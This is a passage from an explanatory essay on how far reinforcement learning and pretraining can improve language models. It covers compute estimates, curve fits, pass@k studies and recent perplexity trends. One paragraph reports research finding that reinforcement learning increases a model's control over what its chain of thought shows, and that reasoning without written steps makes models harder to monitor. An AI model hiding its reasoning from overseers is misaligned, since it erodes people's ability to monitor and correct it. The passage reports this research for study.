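| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord suggests that the move from o1 to o3 may have been like going from the first row to the second. If so, OpenAI paid about 9% more for training and gained as much as it would have from tripling the tokens in every answer. But in July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had already reached the third row. From there, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten.

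Ord also estimates that matching a step between GPT generations, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take a million times more reinforcement learning. Each of those steps used about 100 times more pretraining, and he combines his rule with the exchange rates between training and inference to get the equivalent increase. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, so a millionfold increase would take 200 billion. The estimate multiplies two rough rates and could easily be off by a factor of 100, but even a 10,000-fold increase from Grok 4's level would be far out of reach. Ord expected reinforcement learning to produce one or two more jumps in reasoning, followed by a growing dependence on longer thinking.

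### What a better training recipe changes

Epoch AI accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but adds that the training also lets models do tasks that no amount of inference had made possible before. It mainly objects to the 10,000-fold figure, which Ord read off a few data points without knowing the details of the training. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was a small part of the cost, so later methods have probably done better. If a new method doubled the slope, the same gain would take 100 times more training instead of 10,000.

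Epoch AI's example of a steeper slope comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each of which is one chip running for an hour, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems held back from training. Khatri and colleagues fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

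R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after training compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on that share, however long training continues. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

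The formula also implies that going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute. For ScaleRL, B was 2.01, so the multiple is about 4. When the researchers swapped in an older training objective, B fell to 1.77, which raises the multiple to 4.8. Neither multiple can replace Ord's 10,000, because both measure progress towards a ceiling on problems like those in training, whereas Ord measures points on a separate exam.

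Ceilings also varied between recipes. Calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised an earlier recipe's ceiling from 52% to 61%, well beyond the difference of about 2 points between repeated ScaleRL runs. Some recipes that did better early in training had lower ceilings. The slope of the o1 chart therefore describes OpenAI's methods in 2024 and can't be assumed to apply to reinforcement learning in general.

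Two other changes that raised the ceiling fit Ord's argument better. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but led to a higher final score. Starting from a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, helped even more, and it passed the small model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Longer chains of thought require more compute at inference, and a larger model has to be pretrained first. Khatri and colleagues' results support Epoch AI's doubts about a fixed exchange rate, but also Ord's view that reinforcement learning reaches limits when nothing else is scaled up with it.

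A short stretch of a training curve doesn't show where scores will level off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model for 200 steps and fitted its scores with both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. The team then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run that also included programming problems levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts held up well for mathematics tests and less well for programming and planning.

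### Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

How much reinforcement learning can improve a model also depends on whether it teaches the model new ways to solve problems or only makes it more likely to use ways it learned in pretraining.

In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models, varying the number of attempts allowed per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and often overtook them. The researchers inferred that the base models could already produce the reasoning needed for these answers, and that reinforcement learning had only made successful reasoning more frequent.

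Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 1% of attempts and another in 0.5%. Reinforcement learning then raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to zero, because it reinforces a style of solution that doesn't work on the second problem.

| Model | Average pass@1 | Average pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.75% | 99.7% |
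| After reinforcement learning | 30% | 50% |

Almost any user would prefer the trained model, but it has lost a problem that the base model could solve.

Pass@k can overstate a model's reasoning ability because some right answers come from luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Base models don't guess quite like this, but with so many attempts, some right answers will follow from wrong working. Cheng and colleagues cite research by Wen and colleagues in which grading the reasoning as well as the answer changed the comparison between base and trained models. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise treats success over many attempts as a natural but imperfect measure of what a base model can reason out.

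Whether a base model "already" has an ability also depends on how probable a correct solution must be to count. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost every possible text, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. If any probability above zero counts, reinforcement learning can never add an ability. It is more useful to ask how rare a solution can be in the base model and still become common after training.

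Later experiments had mixed results. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result matched Yue and colleagues': pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a set of programming contests.

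The team then used a language model to sort the Qwen model's solutions by their main strategy, with 16 solutions per question from before training and 16 from after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. In one programming question about finding nearby patterns in a text, all 16 of the base model's solutions compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, which is much faster.

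Sixteen solutions are too few to show that a strategy was new. If the base model used a strategy 5% of the time, it would still be missing from all 16 about 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model of training, that changing how often a model chooses among its existing strategies can widen or narrow coverage, so wider coverage doesn't prove that the model has learned a new strategy.

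Other researchers make stronger claims for reinforcement learning. According to Khatri and colleagues, a 2025 project called ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies beyond those of its base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Yuan and colleagues in which models combined skills from pretraining into new ones. It also mentions a study in which training suddenly succeeded on some problems and failed completely on others.

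Shen and colleagues used chess for their own experiments, where researchers can control everything a model has learned. They pretrained small models on the moves of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and then applied reinforcement learning to puzzles with one correct solution. Because a chess position allows few moves, they could see how training changed how likely the model was to choose each one.

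On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could raise the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. This may be why pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 hardly changed, and sometimes fell, in the larger models. Using the same compute for pretraining often improved pass@16 more.

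Reinforcement learning starts from behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally, and pretraining largely determines what that behaviour is. Reinforcement learning can then make a very rare success common, which in practice gives the user something the base model didn't offer, but it can also remove rare successes elsewhere.

### What a model learns before post-training

Self-correction begins in pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested this by planting errors in chains of thought and having models from different stages of pretraining continue them. The ability to reach the right answer despite the errors appeared early and improved as pretraining went on, before any reinforcement learning. Models recover from planted errors more easily than from their own, so the result doesn't show that a base model reliably checks its own work. But it helps explain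 why R1-Zero could develop checking habits when it was rewarded only for final answers.

Pretraining data influence which habits a model develops. In *Primitives and Paths*, researchers varied the mixture of pretraining text and then applied reinforcement learning. Across several training algorithms and model sizes, the models came to concentrate on patterns they had learned in pretraining, so the same reward produced different behaviour in models pretrained on different mixtures.

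In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, pretraining also determined how well reinforcement learning worked. The lower a model's pretraining loss, the better it solved puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The team found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

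The best way to divide a training budget depends on its size. With little compute, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning can't make up for a weak base model. As the budget grows, further pretraining brings smaller gains and the best share for reinforcement learning rises. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% to 32%. Developers of language models can't copy those percentages, which come from tiny chess models. But the results show that a stronger base model can justify a larger share for reinforcement learning, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean that pretraining has stopped working.

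Better pretraining can also replace some longer thinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing out any steps, and found that this ability improved as the base model's perplexity (the exponential of its pretraining loss) fell. Some architecture changes also improved it. Reinforcement learning instead tended to increase a model's control over what its chain of thought shows. OpenAI's concern was safety, since a model that needs fewer written steps is harder to monitor.

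draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. Correlation leaves the cause open. Larger models usually predict text better and also do more calculation for each token, and either could help them reason silently. Epoch AI had noted in February that this kind of reasoning seemed to be improving exponentially, and that reinforcement learning did not seem to be the reason.

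If the trend continues, newer models may need only a short chain of thought for problems that once needed a long one. Ord's decomposition would then give different shares for these models, even on the same tests, because the base model would start with a higher score and need fewer extra tokens.

### Pretraining in 2026

Ord wrote in October 2025 that the scaling-up of pretraining had "stalled out". Thirteen months later, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported measurements that allow a partial check of that claim. OpenAI had tested its base models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training.

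According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models have since gone below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76.

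Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

Ord's description fit OpenAI's results when he wrote it, because at 0.022 a year the loss would take about four years to fall as much as it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The description no longer fits, because at the new rate the loss falls by more than that in nine months. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) interprets the figures as support for the title's claim. The faster rate is based on less than a year of models from one company and was measured only on code, so progress on other kinds of text may have been different.

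Longer thinking can't explain the acceleration, because OpenAI measured the base models' predictions and says that a chain of thought doesn't lower perplexity. Reasoning models may have contributed to it indirectly by writing training text or helping with the research.

Pretraining is clearly improving again, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement comes from larger training runs. More compute, better text and better architectures all lower the loss, and Ord's claim was about compute.

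They don't show the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning either, and the figures that do are from 2025. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the compute used for its pretraining, while xAI's chart showed Grok 4 using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. These figures vary too much, and the models are too old, to show how laboratories divide their compute now.

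Pachocki thinks pretraining supplies the intelligence and other methods mostly harness it. An earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), describes reasoning training as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". This view fits the evidence on self-correction in pretraining, but it doesn't mean that reasoning training contributes little to progress.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well but came out at different times. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. By this estimate, about half of the progress in open reasoning models came from something other than better text prediction.

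That half includes reinforcement learning, longer thinking and every other improvement after pretraining, so it can't be compared with Ord's percentages. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. The share might well have been lower at OpenAI since February, when pretraining began to improve much faster, unless the methods that build on it have also sped up.
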